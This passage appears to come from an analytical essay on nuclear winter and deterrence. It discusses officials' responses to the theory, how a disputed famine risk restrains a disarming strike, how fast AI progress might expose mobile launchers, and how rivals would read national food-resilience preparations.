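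Other advisers to the government were less reassuring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, consultants told the Defense Nuclear Agency that moving people from cities to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a 1988 study by several US agencies that projected severe disruption to the production, processing and distribution of food. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Officials therefore knew about the danger to food, but there is no public sign that it changed their war plans.

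The Soviet record is similar, although Soviet officials publicly accepted the theory at once and used it to attack American plans for limited nuclear war. Scouras and his co-authors found no record that the Soviet Union changed its weapons or strategy in response. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to action, but they found little evidence from the 1980s to support this.

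In their 2024 report, the physicists Scouras, Ice and Proper give four reasons for the later loss of interest: the Cold War ended, the remedies looked impractical, the science stayed uncertain, and many officials saw the leading scientists as campaigners against nuclear weapons. In the 2023 essay they add that government experts on weapons effects had missed the smoke problem entirely, and that some of them were embarrassed, then resentful, and finally sceptical. They also observe that people's views on nuclear winter closely match their views on nuclear weapons, which suggests that evidence alone has not decided the argument on either side.

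They recommend more research into both the science and the policy. They support hedging in principle, including food stocks and seed banks, but first want to know how it would affect deterrence. They reject deep cuts in arsenals as unrealistic.

Official attitudes have not changed much since. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, complains that the National Academies' 2025 review opens with Weinberger's sentence from forty years earlier. He also reports that, among the nuclear-armed states, China voted for the new UN study of nuclear war, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against it, and the others abstained. Voting for a study commits China to little, so its support is weak evidence about its war plans.

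### Whether a disputed risk deters

Officials may believe the science and still stay silent about it. Deterrence depends on what each side thinks the other believes, and Scouras and his colleagues explain in their 2023 essay why a government might hide its fears. Each side benefits if only its rival fears nuclear winter. A state that openly said retaliating could starve its own people would raise doubts about whether it would retaliate, which might invite an attack. So neither side wants to be the first to admit concern.

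The essay describes three cases. If both sides ignore nuclear winter, as they do now, war may be slightly more likely and the world is unprepared for the result. If both fear it, a large war becomes less likely, but leaders might feel safer using one or two weapons because they expect the other side to stop there. If only one side fears it, the other can take bigger risks in a crisis and expect its rival to back down.

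A leader that could feed itself would move towards the third case. It could act more boldly because its rival would face hunger and it would not. Winter-Levy describes crises between nuclear powers as a contest of nerves more than of strength, and secure food would help the leader keep its nerve. This advantage is limited, because a rival that expects to be destroyed anyway has little reason to hold back over the effects on the climate, and its submarines may already have orders to fire.

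Even a risk that scientists dispute can deter a leader who needs to be almost certain of success. Suppose a leader is 95 percent sure that its first strike and shield will work, and 80 percent sure that smoke will not ruin its harvests. If the two are independent, its chance of avoiding both defeat and famine is 76 percent, which a cautious leader would find much worse than 95 percent. If it could feed everyone whatever the weather, that chance would return to 95 percent. Secure food therefore matters most to a leader who takes the science seriously, because one who dismisses it would not have been deterred by the risk of famine anyway.

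### The gamble of a disarming strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think even 95 percent would be too low, and Winter-Levy calls the decision to attack "a huge gamble". They argue mainly from the rival's weapons and don't mention soot. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment, and Winter-Levy notes that one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system enough to act if it reported the location of every Chinese weapon.

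Rivals can also make the gamble worse at little cost by covering roads with netting, building decoys and driving their launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Some countries have arranged to retaliate even if an attack kills their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger a response automatically.

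The main objection comes from supporters of damage limitation, a school of thought that Winter-Levy says has long shaped US government policy. They think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so an imperfect strike is enough if it reduces the damage to a level the attacker can bear. Pimpale takes this possibility seriously because a successful strike could end a great-power war within hours. Winter-Levy accepts that what counts as bearable depends on the leader and on what is at stake, so technology cannot settle it.

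He and Lalwani make an exception for very fast AI progress. If AI gives one state new military abilities faster than its rivals can adapt, the rivals' weapons would be exposed for a time. The most dangerous advance might be one that nobody can see, such as software that suddenly lets a state find mobile launchers in satellite images it already has. A network of ocean sensors or a missile shield is much easier to notice, so rivals would have time to respond. Even then, the two expect testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow a government down when AI progress is fast. They also think leaders would find the horrors of nuclear war easier to picture than the consequences of losing an AI race.

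A breakthrough in software might give a leader an opening of a few months, but building one protein plant takes at least half a year, and building hundreds takes longer. The leader with the best chance of a surprise attack might have no more food than any other country, unless it had prepared earlier for some other reason. The risk of famine would restrain it more than it would restrain a leader that had spent five years openly building a shield and storing food. That restraint would disappear if the surprise attack burned few cities, or if the leader trusted the lowest soot estimates.

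### How a rival would read food preparations

If secure food makes a leader bolder, its rivals may see food preparations as a warning. A government that built hundreds of protein plants and stored several years of grain would look as if it were preparing for a war it expected to survive. Strategists have long worried about civil defence for the same reason. Scouras and his colleagues warn that preparations could make nuclear war more likely if they weakened deterrence.

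Rivals could also see the same preparations as a sign of fear. A state that spends heavily on protection against nuclear winter evidently thinks it might happen, and by the logic of the 2023 essay, its rivals might conclude that it would hesitate to use its own weapons. Which conclusion they draw probably depends on what else the state is building. Grain stores look like a precaution if the country has no missile shield, but they could look like the last step before an attack if it already has one and can track its rival's submarines.

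A good reply to the worry is that these foods protect people from dangers that have nothing to do with the leader's plans. A huge volcanic eruption or a war between India and Pakistan could darken the sky over countries that had done nothing to cause it, so countries without nuclear weapons have as much reason to prepare as those with them. And because the nuclear powers have never publicly counted on nuclear winter to deter anyone, protection against it weakens deterrence only slightly as they now practise it.

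That last point would be weaker if AI undermined the rest of deterrence. If one state could stop nearly all retaliation, hunger might be one of the few physical penalties left for attacking cities, and removing it would matter. But forgoing resilient food would leave billions of people exposed to famine in the hope that the danger restrains a leader who may not believe in it. That is a bad choice, since an accident or a regional war could cause the same famine.

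A government could do a good deal to make its preparations look defensive by publishing its plans, sharing seed and factory designs, and helping importing countries build their own plants. It could also invite rivals to join trials of the new foods, which would cost little and reveal few secrets. Rivals would have much better grounds for alarm if the government kept its food reserve secret, sized it only for its own population and filled it while expanding its missile defences.
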